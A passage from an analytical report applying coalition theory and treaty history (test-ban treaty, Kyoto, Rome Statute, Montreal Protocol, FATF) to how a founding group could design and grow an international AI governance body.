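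The real position may be worse than in the example, where the large state's behaviour doesn't change. Barrett distinguishes free riding from leakage, in which the restricted activity continues in, or moves to, places outside the agreement. If strict rules in Canada or France led a company to train its models in the United States, the founding states would lose the business and the danger would hardly fall. An absent power might then gain from both the members' caution and the companies that moved their training there. Barrett points out that fear of leakage can also make members more willing to use trade penalties against outsiders, because the penalties protect their own industries.

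Finus notes that almost all of these models also simplify by treating a country as a single decision-maker and leaving out its domestic politics. American companies signed the Paris Call without their government, so a founding group might obtain some restraint from companies in an absent power. None of the calculations above account for this possibility.

### Other reasons to join

Free riding is a smaller problem for some kinds of cooperation than it is for restraint. Agreeing on common methods for testing AI models, for example, is partly what economists call a coordination game, in which each party wants to do whatever the others are doing. If Japan and Britain test models in the same way, each can use the other's results, and neither gains much by adopting a different method. A small group can start such work without the major developers and benefit straight away. This probably helps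 explain why the network of safety institutes has lasted through a change of American president.

Membership can also require little of a state, as it does for countries with no frontier AI companies. In the example, if a small state gave up less through restraint than the 0.1 it gets back, it would restrain itself whatever other states did. Barrett mentions an old worry that states may keep the promises in such treaties so reliably because they promise only what they would have done anyway. Many signatures on an agreement that requires little are therefore weak evidence that states have overcome free riding.

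Where membership does impose a burden, a state needs a benefit that outsiders cannot share to have reason to join. In the example, a small state inside the group of eight loses 0.2, but it would gain 0.7 if it stayed out while the other seven went ahead. Membership would have to offer a private benefit worth more than 0.9 to make joining the better choice.

One possible reason to join is to gain influence over the rules. India's absence from the cybercrime convention suggests that governments care about being present when the text is written. But influence is worth much more if the rules later bind the major developers. Suppose influence is worth 3 to a small state if the major developers join, and nothing if they don't. The state should then join if it thinks the chance of their joining is above 30%.

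Expertise is a more certain benefit of joining, because a government that belongs to the institutes' network learns how other countries test models and keeps that knowledge even if the network never grows. Few countries could build the same skills alone. Membership also prepares countries for later rules, since officials who already know how to assess a frontier model can apply an international standard sooner and negotiate over one more competently. Members can gain these benefits without the United States or China, although those countries' companies make the models that testers most need to examine.

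States are more likely to join for these benefits when the body's tasks are modest. The benefits can justify the salaries of a testing institute or the cost of a yearly meeting, but a country is unlikely to hold back its own profitable AI industry to get them.

### Rival accounts of how bodies grow

The theory of stable coalitions takes each state's preferences as fixed. Other scholars think a small founding group can change what outsiders want or what they can get.

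Many organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that this can be a rational response to the trade-off between depth, meaning how much an agreement demands of its members, and breadth, meaning how many states belong. Suppose nine governments prefer rules of strictness 1 to 9 respectively, and a body adopts the middle preference of its members. The rules have strictness 5 if all nine are founders, but 8 if only the three that want the strictest rules are. The founders can then admit other states one by one, as each comes to prefer membership under strict rules to exclusion, and can require a large majority to loosen the rules.

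Gilligan (2004) doubts that the best-known organisations grew like this. The founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, did not restrict membership to free traders. They admitted India on its independence, although it was among the most protectionist states in the world. Much of the later growth came from former colonies of members, which received easy entry. Gilligan also argues that the trade-off is weaker when members can accept different obligations, as they did with tariffs. An AI body could likewise place heavier duties on states that host frontier developers, but those states are the most likely to refuse.

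A founding group might instead ask little of its members so that more will join. Barrett's analysis supports this for problems where the total cost falls as more countries share the work, such as climate change. However, in an experiment reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), coalitions that required less of their members did not attract more of them, contrary to the theory. More people joined, and they contributed more, when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound everyone. How members set the terms seems to have mattered at least as much as how demanding the terms were. This favours drafting rules with the states that the founders hope to attract, rather than presenting them with a finished text.

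Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* (2000) that some governments join an organisation even though they preferred the world before it existed. They join because the founders can go ahead without them, which removes the option of keeping things as they were. Suppose a state values the old situation at 5, membership at 3 and exclusion at 1. It would vote against creating the organisation but join once it existed. Gruber calls the founders' advantage "go-it-alone power" and applies the idea to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Rosecrance's review of the book, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits it with new insight into why states join but disputes its explanation of why international institutions have multiplied.

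Gruber and the theorists of free riding reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about how cooperation affects outsiders. Outsiders benefit when other states restrain pollution, so they have a reason to stay out, but they may lose customers when other states form a trading bloc, which gives them a reason to join. An AI body could have either effect. Outsiders can free ride if its members only slow their own research, but they lose by staying out if members admit approved models to their markets and exclude others. However, only founders whom others cannot do without have go-it-alone power. The United States has it in AI, and China increasingly does. The EU may have it because of its market size, but most of the countries that signed the Nordic call do not.

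Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), are more hopeful about weaker states. They argue that activists and sympathetic governments promote a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, until enough states accept it that others follow out of concern for their reputation. Norms rarely spread quickly before about a third of the world's states have adopted them. The campaign against landmines succeeded in this way in 1997, when 122 states signed a treaty banning the weapons, although the United States, Russia and China did not.

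A third of the UN's members is about 65 countries, far more than joined the Nordic call. The New Delhi declaration passed that number, but it contained no commitment that could become a norm. Numbers are also not enough, because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states. Britain and France were critical to the landmine campaign because they made landmines. For frontier AI, the critical states are chiefly the two that have stayed out, so the landmine ban is a less encouraging precedent than it first appears.

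### What the record of exits and closures shows

Researchers have assembled large datasets on how international organisations lose members and end. These datasets are relevant to all of these theories, although researchers did not build them to test the theories.

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018), the largest study of closures, covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. It compares the organisations with one another and uses survival analysis to relate their features to their risk of ending over time. Organisations with many and varied members tended to last longer, and states often preferred creating a new organisation to reforming an old one. Her later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, adds case studies and finds that outside shocks were a leading cause of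 closure.

The correlation between larger membership and survival is not strong evidence against starting small with like-minded states. Causation may run the other way, because useful organisations attract members and older ones have had longer to gain them. Survival also does not show that an organisation requires much of its members. On Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument, a broad organisation could last longer because it requires so little. The political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were dead or "zombies", which continue to exist but do very little.

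Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas recorded about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, or around three a year worldwide. They tested whether nationalist governments, features of the organisation or international politics best predicted an exit. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members and when other states had already left. Nationalism was not the main factor, although Choi later gave it a larger role.

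Very different aims among members therefore lead some to leave, even though organisations with varied members tend to last. Both findings can hold if organisations usually survive losing a member. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that withdrawals generally kill organisations. A working paper on the same question, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reports that the risk of an organisation dying rises with the share of members that leave. The departure of a region's dominant state was associated with survival, and many of the states that left came back.

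This fits badly with the example of ten equal states, in which each of the four members is indispensable and one exit ends all restraint. Real organisations seem able to lose a member without collapsing. Their members probably also receive benefits that the example omits, such as information and influence. But the example concerns restraint, and an organisation can formally exist long after its members have stopped restraining themselves.

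The data on departures fit Gruber's account better. By 2026 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had counted 488 exits since 1914. Their total is larger partly because it starts earlier and probably also because it includes states that an organisation suspended. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) concludes that withdrawals are typically strategic, costly and temporary. If leaving is costly, dissatisfied members have a reason to stay, as Gruber supposed. But states often leave to obtain changes, which suggests that some have more bargaining power than his account of trapped losers allows. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from dozens of international bodies, and other members will have to decide how much to offer for its return.

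The evidence on norms is indirect. Exits spread from one state to another, much as Finnemore and Sikkink say acceptance of norms does, so a body that grew because states imitated one another could also lose members that way.

The survival of older organisations after a powerful member left is weak evidence about whether an AI body founded without the United States would last. When the United States left UNESCO, the organisation already had decades of staff, rules and habits, many of them paid for with American money. A new AI body would have none of these. The datasets also count only formal organisations, which excludes informal agreements such as the Nordic call and the Paris Call. Of the recent AI initiatives, only China's WAICO clearly resembles the organisations they cover. If size and variety do help an organisation to last, WAICO's 38 members, which range from Belarus to Brazil, improve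 its odds of still existing in twenty years, though it could last that long without ever inspecting an AI developer.

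## Founding rules that admit, exclude or wait for the major powers

Founders who want to restrain themselves only if the large states do the same can write that condition into their treaty. It belongs in the entry-into-force rule, the clause that says how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. Four treaties have used very different rules:

| Treaty | Date of text | Ratifications needed | Outcome |
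|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | December 1997 | 55 parties, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions | In force February 2005, without the United States |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | July 1998 | Any 60 states | In force July 2002, without the United States, Russia or China |
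| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | July 2017 | Any 50 states | In force January 2021, without any nuclear-armed state |

### Waiting for named states

Parties to the test-ban treaty promise not to carry out any nuclear explosion. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the negotiations, explains how the list of 44 states came about. Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that the treaty should not take effect until every state then able to test a weapon had joined. Diplomats took these to be the five declared nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) plus India, Israel and Pakistan. When Britain suggested a formula covering only these eight, India, China and Israel complained that it singled them out.

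The negotiators therefore looked for longer lists that happened to include all eight. They settled on the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva.

By the end of August 2026, 179 states had ratified the test ban treaty, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Six of the nine are among the eight states that the negotiators had in mind. The other three, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, can hold up the treaty only because the negotiators used a longer list to disguise their aim.

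The more states that must ratify, the less likely it is that all of them will, even if each is fairly willing. If 44 states each had a 98% chance of ratifying, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 41%.

The rule also antagonised one of the states it was supposed to bring in. A May 1996 draft required ratification by 37 countries that were providing monitoring stations or laboratories. India called this coercion and withdrew its facilities from the monitoring network. It later vetoed the treaty in Geneva, so supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly for adoption. According to the Acronym Institute, the rule gave India a cause, or an excuse, for its veto.

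In June 1996 the chairman of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, had proposed that the treaty wait only five years for the listed states to ratify. After that, 75 ratifications would bring it into effect unless a ratifying state asked for a conference. The conference could still bring the treaty into effect by a two-thirds vote. A state that had ratified but opposed going ahead could postpone its obligations until the remaining listed states joined.

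Most delegations, including the United States and France, wanted some flexibility of this kind, but Russia and Britain rejected the proposal. The treaty has 179 ratifications, so it would very probably be in force under that proposal. An earlier American idea would not have brought the treaty into force either, because it required 40 states plus all five declared nuclear powers.

The final text lets the ratifying states hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but it does not let them waive the condition. Some delegates called these meetings "handwringing" conferences. One held in September 2025 produced a *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), which states that the prospect of entry into force "remains unclear". The members also cannot easily change the rule, because the treaty's amendment procedure is available only after the treaty takes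 effect.

Even before the treaty enters into force, states that have signed it have a duty of good faith to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, which gives the United States and China a reason not to test. Most of the monitoring network is already running, but the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force, as its head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026.

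A state can also reverse its ratification more easily while a treaty is not in force. Russia cited parity with the United States when it revoked its ratification. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

Fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may have contributed to this decline, but it was not the only cause, because the United States, Russia and Britain had all stopped testing before that year.

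### Starting with whoever ratifies

The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed 60 ratifications to enter into force, but no particular state had to be among them. Case Matrix Network's commentary on the Statute's final clauses, *Article 119 Settlement of disputes*, records that some governments wanted a lower number. Others replied that the court needed enough members to be legitimate. Their argument was stronger because the court can try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory. The sixtieth ratification came in April 2002, less than four years after the Rome conference.

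The nuclear ban treaty took effect even faster, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. All nine boycotted its first review conference in late 2026, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The treaty's 75 parties asked those nine states to keep nuclear weapons under human control as AI enters command systems. Another 46 countries attended as observers, so the parties could at least address some states outside the treaty.

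The International Criminal Court gained more from starting early than the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did. The court could investigate crimes on its members' territory from its first day, regardless of which countries stayed out, whereas the treaty's parties had no nuclear weapons to give up. Similarly, a rule that brings an AI agreement into force after a set number of ratifications, whichever countries they come from, would suit shared work on testing better than limits on training frontier models.

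### How the Kyoto rule gave Russia a veto

The Kyoto Protocol, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries, combined a number of ratifications with a measure of importance. At least 55 parties had to ratify, including industrial countries that had produced 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. At first no single country could block it. Even the United States, with 36.1% of those emissions, left enough for the others to reach the threshold:

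- All industrial countries: 100%.
- Without the United States: 100 − 36.1 = 63.9%, which is enough.
- Without the United States and Russia: 63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5%, which is too little.

After the Bush administration pulled out in March 2001, the protocol could lose only another 8.9 percentage points and still take effect. Russia had 17.4, enough to block it alone. Japan, with about 8.5%, fell just short of a veto until Australia, with about 2%, also refused to ratify. The Los Angeles Times' *Negotiators Reach Deal on Kyoto Climate Pact Rules* called ratification by both Russia and Japan essential. Foreign Policy In Focus' *After Marrakesh*, a critical account, also includes Canada and Australia in a "Gang of Four" with veto power, but neither had a large enough share to block the protocol alone.

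At the climate talks in Marrakesh in November 2001, Russia wanted more credit for carbon absorbed by its forests, although governments had already agreed on its allowance in Bonn that July. edie's *Russia stalls final outcome of international climate talks* reports that Russia threatened to block the whole agreement. The talks ran hours over time and ended with concessions to Japan and Russia, according to *Kyoto Negotiators Reach 11th-Hour Accord* (2001).

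Russia still did not ratify the protocol. It was also negotiating with the European Union over the terms of its entry into the World Trade Organization, and one dispute was over domestic gas prices. An April commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2004) called the protocol a "big, valuable card" for Russia. It proposed that Russia promise to raise its gas prices by about 20% a year for five or six years, to between 2.5 and 3 times their starting level, and that the EU ask for little else. It described this as a substantial concession by the EU.

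On 21 May 2004 President Vladimir Putin announced that the EU had given way on some points in trade talks with Russia, and said this would "inevitably have an impact on our positive attitude to the Kyoto process". Douma and Ratsiborinskaya conclude in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol* that Moscow's hostility to the protocol was very likely part of a strategy to win such concessions. Russia's lower house approved ratification that October by 334 votes to 73, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. The EU had approved the protocol in May 2002 and then waited more than two and a half years for Russia.

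Russia gave up very little in return. Its target allowed it to emit as much as in 1990, but its economy had shrunk so far that emissions in 1999 were 38% below that level. It could hope to sell the surplus to other countries, although Douma and Ratsiborinskaya point out that the American refusal probably reduced the price. The refusal also made Russia's signature more valuable.

The Kyoto rule let the protocol take effect without its largest absentee, which the test-ban rule would not have allowed, but it gave bargaining power to the next largest country. When founders of an AI treaty are one large state short of the threshold, they should expect that state to gain similar power.

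### Who may join, and after accepting what

Major powers that are outside a treaty when it enters into force need a way to join later. Any state can accede to the Rome Statute, and any state will be able to accede to the test-ban treaty once it takes effect. But the Council of Europe's AI convention has a unanimity rule, so a single party could block China from joining for reasons unrelated to AI.

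A treaty can also be open to all states on terms that the most important ones will not accept. The *2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Centre for International Law, 2017) gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. It can first dismantle its weapons programme and have an international authority verify this. Or it can join while still armed, if it immediately takes its weapons off operational status and submits a plan within 60 days for destroying them by a deadline that the existing parties set. It must also bear the cost. These conditions fit the treaty's purpose, but they mean that the absent powers must agree to give up their nuclear weapons before they can join.

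The Rome Statute was slightly more accommodating. For its first seven years, a new member could refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its citizens or on its territory, an option the founders hoped would attract hesitant states. But the statute does not allow reservations, which are declarations that exempt a state from parts of a treaty. When Uruguay ratified with a declaration that put its constitution ahead of the statute, eight European states objected, and Uruguay withdrew the declaration in 2008.

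Only France and Colombia used the option. France was a significant gain because it is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and had troops abroad, and it gave up the exemption early. The offer did not bring in the United States, Russia or China, so transitional periods may mainly help bring in governments that already want to join.

Amendment rules also affect states that join late. Members of the International Criminal Court could not propose amendments for the first seven years, and most amendments need ratification by seven-eighths of the members. These rules protect the founders' text, but they leave a major power that joins later with little hope of changing it. A government that has not joined might reasonably ask for a new negotiation before it considers doing so.

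### Reserved seats and weighted votes

Powerful states are more willing to join a body that guarantees them a say. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board of governors has 35 members. The outgoing board designates about 13 states as the most advanced in nuclear technology, including some chosen so that every region has a designated member, and the full membership elects the rest. In practice the leading nuclear states are always on the board, but each has only one vote and no veto.

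The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial difficulty, weights its members' votes. Each member's quota, based largely on the size of its economy, determines how much it pays in and most of its voting power. The most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them alone.

Weighted votes favor the powers that were strong when the members set the weights. In 2010 the International Monetary Fund's members agreed to give China and other emerging economies a larger share of the votes, but the change took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress took five years to approve it. An AI body's weights might become outdated sooner, since shares of compute can change much faster than shares of the world economy.

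In the test-ban treaty negotiations, the nuclear states and some regional powers wanted assured seats on the treaty's executive council. Japan and the G-21, a group of mostly non-aligned states, rejected permanent seats on principle. African states complained that they had too few seats, and Pakistan objected to letting the IAEA determine which states had nuclear capabilities.

The compromise appears in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). It divides 51 council seats among six regions. Each region fills at least a third of its seats according to members' nuclear capabilities, along with criteria such as monitoring stations, expertise and payments to the budget. Rounding up for each region gives at least 20 such seats. Another six rotate alphabetically so that no country is permanently excluded. Each council member has one vote, and substantive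 decisions need a two-thirds majority, so the five declared nuclear powers would need 13 other states to block one.

This arrangement satisfied most of the states that wanted assured seats, without naming any of them. It evidently did not deter many others, since 179 states have ratified. But the treaty is not in force, so the council has never met and nobody knows whether smaller members would accept its decisions.

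The IAEA and the IMF give powerful states privileges and still have nearly worldwide membership, so they offer little evidence that such privileges keep other states away. But their members receive nuclear technology or access to loans. A government that gets nothing similar from an AI body has less reason to accept a lower rank in it.

### Clauses for an AI body

Two published drafts of AI treaties take nearly opposite approaches. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the agreement takes effect 60 days after any two states have ratified it, and other states can accede. If the first two were small, however, they would have no frontier developers to restrain and little money. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members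 of its governing council, which can later admit others. This would include the most important powers from the start, but middle powers could not set it up themselves.

A founding group that wants to start without the United States or China, but leave room for them to join, could set different entry-into-force rules for different duties. The organisation, its testing standards and its incident reporting could start after perhaps 15 or 20 ratifications, roughly the number of countries that first signed the Nordic call. Limits on developing models could take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified, so members could work together straight away without being bound by those limits in the meantime.

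The founders would do better to name the United States and China than to copy Kyoto's percentage, and a list of two would at least be much shorter than the test-ban treaty's list of 44. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, so a 55% threshold would give the United States a veto and make China optional. The threshold would have to be above 90% to guarantee that neither could be left out, and a few smaller states might then also be able to block entry into force. Members would also argue about whether they had reached the threshold, because estimates of smuggled chips in China vary widely.

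If the rules name them, the limits might never take effect, and whichever country ratified last could demand concessions, as Russia did. A waiver like Ramaker's would remove the deadlock but weaken the condition, because the United States could simply wait if it expected the other members to restrain themselves after five years anyway. The founders must choose between a credible condition and a guaranteed start. For limits on development, the credible condition probably matters more, since the founders' restraint alone would achieve little.

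The founding rules could guarantee a seat on the governing council, with one vote, to any member that meets a published criterion, such as hosting more than 5% of the world's AI compute. The United States and China would qualify on joining, and few if any other countries would. If votes were proportional to compute, the United States could outvote all other members combined. One vote per seat avoids this, though the United States may consider one vote too little. A stronger offer would be to require that decisions on frontier models have the support of a majority of the members that host such models, as well as a majority of all members. If only the United States and China were hosts, each would have a veto, which the founders would have to accept.

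Accession should not require a unanimous vote. If any state that accepts the basic duties can join automatically, the founders lose the power to keep out a government they distrust, but no single member can exclude a major developer. The founders could also offer newcomers a short exemption from the more intrusive duties. A seven-year exemption would be far too long because downloadable models trail the most advanced ones by only months, and even a one-year exemption would leave some models outside the rules.

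The remaining choice is whether to promise that the main rules can be reopened when the United States or China joins, with changes requiring the support of perhaps two-thirds of the members. The promise would give each country some reason to expect that it could still influence the text. But companies and governments that had already adapted to the first version would face new costs, and a country that had not yet joined could use the promise to demand weaker rules as a condition of joining.

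## What has brought outsiders in later

A fair accession clause lets a state join a body but gives it no reason to. Founders of earlier bodies have given outsiders reasons to join by restricting trade with them, paying them, blacklisting them, or rewriting terms they disliked. Other bodies have grown without these measures because they required very little of their members.

### Trade penalties and the ozone treaty

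Members of the Montreal Protocol agree to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics factories. Twenty-three states and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987, according to a 1991 law review article by Gallagher. It had 72 members by June 1991 and 163 by September 1997, and every UN member state now belongs.

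The founders of the Montreal Protocol already included the largest users of CFCs. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and American industry alone used about a third. Large economies were therefore drawing in smaller ones and future rivals, which is easier than drawing in a superpower.

UNEP's *Article 4*, a page from the UN's environment programme, gives the original rules on trade with non-members. After later changes, they worked in stages:

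- From January 1990, members banned imports of the main CFCs, and of the halons used in fire extinguishers, from non-members.
- From January 1993, they also banned exports of these chemicals to non-members.
- By May 1993, they had to ban imports from non-members of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.
- They were also to consider a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics. They dropped this idea in 1993 because the traces were too costly to detect, or undetectable.

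A non-member could avoid the import bans if it supplied data showing that it was keeping to the treaty's limits and the members agreed that it was. The bans therefore penalized unrestricted use of the chemicals rather than non-membership, which probably made them easier to defend as fair. Exporting members also had a reason to get their customers to join, because from 1993 they could no longer subtract sales to non-members when calculating their own consumption.

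South Korea is perhaps the most important example of a country that the trade rules brought in, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992, a year before members gave up on banning goods made with CFCs, so a threat they never carried out may have been much of the reason it joined. The OECD lists other motives, including public concern about the ozone layer and the prospect of technical help.

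The OECD lists import bans in force from 1990, so Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, overstates the case when he writes that members never imposed the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. He is closer to right that the restrictions had little trade left to stop, since the main producers had joined before some of the wider bans were due.

The trade rules became harsher for outsiders as the treaty grew. Suppose a state loses 2.5 by joining, after counting the benefits of membership, and loses 0.5 for each member it trades with while it stays out.

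| Existing members | Loss from staying out | Net cost of joining | Does the state join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | No |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Indifferent |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

Once there are six members, each state that joins gives those still outside a stronger reason to follow, until all have joined. Economists call this tipping. It is the opposite of free riding, in which each new member makes staying out more attractive.

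A group that starts below the tipping point gets no such help. If four founders faced these costs, any one of them would save 2.5 by leaving and lose 1.5, so they would need another reason to stay. In practice, the founders' share of an outsider's trade matters more than their number. For South Korea's electronics companies, the United States and Europe mattered more than dozens of small members would have.

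### Climate clubs

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models a climate agreement that, unlike the Kyoto Protocol, penalises countries for staying out. Members adopt a minimum price on carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if it gains from membership.

| Minimum carbon price per ton | No tariff | 2% tariff | Higher tariffs |
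|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | No region joins | All or nearly all join | All join |
| $50 | No region joins | About 3 join, and membership is unstable | 13 join at 6% |
| $100 | No region joins | Few or none join | About 4 join at 9%; some stay out even at 10% |

In Nordhaus's model, at a carbon price of $50 a ton, a 5% tariff on outsiders was enough to achieve more than 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, the club achieved little until the tariff reached 10%, because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive but doesn't change how much a given tariff harms outsiders. When Nordhaus started the model with Kyoto's original group and no tariff, the group dissolved in every simulation.

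Nordhaus also calculated whether the United States would gain from joining a climate club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, assuming that all the other rich countries had joined. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. About 70% of that change comes from what the United States would gain by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, and this gain would disappear if everyone joined. He also assumes that new trade rules would forbid outsiders to retaliate.

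A climate club can still bring in outsiders even if they can retaliate. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) lets outsiders respond with their own trade taxes and calculates the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. With the EU as the only founder, the club achieved 33% of the ideal cut in emissions. With the EU and the United States as founders, the price could reach $53 a ton and the club achieved about 45% of the ideal cut. Adding China raised the price to $89 and the cut to 68% of the ideal. Founders with a smaller market could still bring everyone in, but only with a lower carbon price. In Bourany (2024), by contrast, the best club needs a 50% tariff, and several fossil-fuel producers still stay out.

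These simulations assume governments that care only about national income. Barrett doubts that real governments would carry out severe threats, because punishments usually become less credible as they get harsher, and because a state that considers the rules unfair may start a trade war. He adds that the penalties must also apply to members that break the rules, or states could join just to avoid the penalties.

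A credible threat can move even the United States, however. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start in December 2003. But the steel tariffs were of modest importance, and the United States had already accepted the rules under which the EU acted.

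Members of an AI body could similarly bar models whose developers refuse outside checks. Under the ozone treaty, customs officers could identify a refrigerator that contained CFCs, but not a circuit board cleaned with them. A regulator could likewise block an unapproved chatbot but would struggle to recognise software that a foreign company had written with one. If Nordhaus's result carries over, a penalty that persuades a state to accept shared testing may be far too small to make the United States or China limit its own frontier development.

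### The ozone fund

The trade rules alone did not bring in the largest developing countries. The treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years to meet its limits if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. Even so, very few apart from Mexico joined before 1990. India and China, which had nearly 40% of the world's people, made clear that they would join only with adequate financial help. They had a strong bargaining position because growing demand for refrigerators in large developing countries could have cancelled out the cuts made elsewhere.

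At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying with the treaty. The fund began on an interim basis in January 1991, with a budget of $160 million for three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. China joined the treaty in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Joining also gave developing countries a say over the money, because they hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that approves projects.

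The example above shows why such payments can be good value. Suppose a treaty has four members, two short of the tipping point. If the members pay one outsider 0.6, its cost of joining falls from 2.5 to 1.9, less than the 2 it loses by staying out. A fifth member raises the loss for the remaining outsiders to 2.5, so a payment of 0.1 is enough to bring in a sixth. Everyone else then joins without payment. The OECD describes a similar sequence, in which the fund brought in India and China, and the trade rules then made joining the best choice for practically every other country.

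If outsiders foresee this, they may all hold out for money. Nordhaus warns that payments can also break up a coalition, because members keep reopening how to divide the gains. If three states share 300 units equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and someone can then outbid that deal too. The ozone fund avoided this, perhaps because it paid only for agreed extra costs and used a common eligibility test.

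The money brought countries into the ozone treaty well before it reduced pollution. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of the main CFCs and halons nearly doubled and India's almost tripled. The treaty allowed these increases because developing countries did not have to freeze their use of CFCs until 1999 or end it until 2010. This delay was tolerable for ozone but would be far too long for frontier AI.

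Payment also suits recipients that are short of money. A fund for testing laboratories might attract governments in Africa and Asia that have little AI expertise, but neither the United States nor China needs the money. To attract either country, founders would have to offer something it cannot easily buy, such as credible assurance about what the other is doing.

### How a blacklist reaches a government

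The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it by declaration, without a treaty, at their Paris summit in July 1989. It began with 16 members: the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force*. By its 30th anniversary it had 36 countries and two regional organisations as members (FATF, 2019), and Saudi Arabia and Indonesia have since joined, bringing the total to 40. Nine regional bodies apply its standards to most other countries, so its rules cover far more governments than its membership does.

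It has published lists of countries with weak controls since 2000. The present system works roughly as follows:

1. Assessors from other governments examine a country's laws and how well they work in practice.
2. A country with poor results usually has about a year to improve. If it does not, the task force's members can agree to list it. The "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix their failings by a deadline, and the "blacklist" is for the most serious cases.
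3. Regulators in other countries warn their banks about the listed country. For blacklisted countries, the task force calls for extra checks and sometimes for restrictions on business.
4. Banks can face heavy fines for handling criminal money, so they demand more documents, delay payments or close accounts.
5. Companies and banks in the listed country pay more or lose business, and they press their government to act.
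6. The government changes its laws and procedures, and the task force removes it from the list after a visit to check.

A summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, emphasises the fourth and fifth steps, in which banks moved services away from blacklisted countries and people with economic or political influence there then pushed for rules that met the standards. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that even a grey listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. No treaty obliges the listed government to do anything, and most of the pressure comes from banks protecting themselves.

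Russia was one of 15 countries and territories on the task force's first blacklist, in June 2000. It passed a law against money laundering in August 2001, then set up an agency to track suspicious payments. The task force took it off the list in October 2002 and admitted it as a member in June 2003. The listing was probably only part of the reason, since Russia also wanted foreign investment and closer ties with the G7. China joined in 2007 and India in 2010, although the task force had listed neither. In February 2023 the members suspended Russia because of its war in Ukraine but did not blacklist it.

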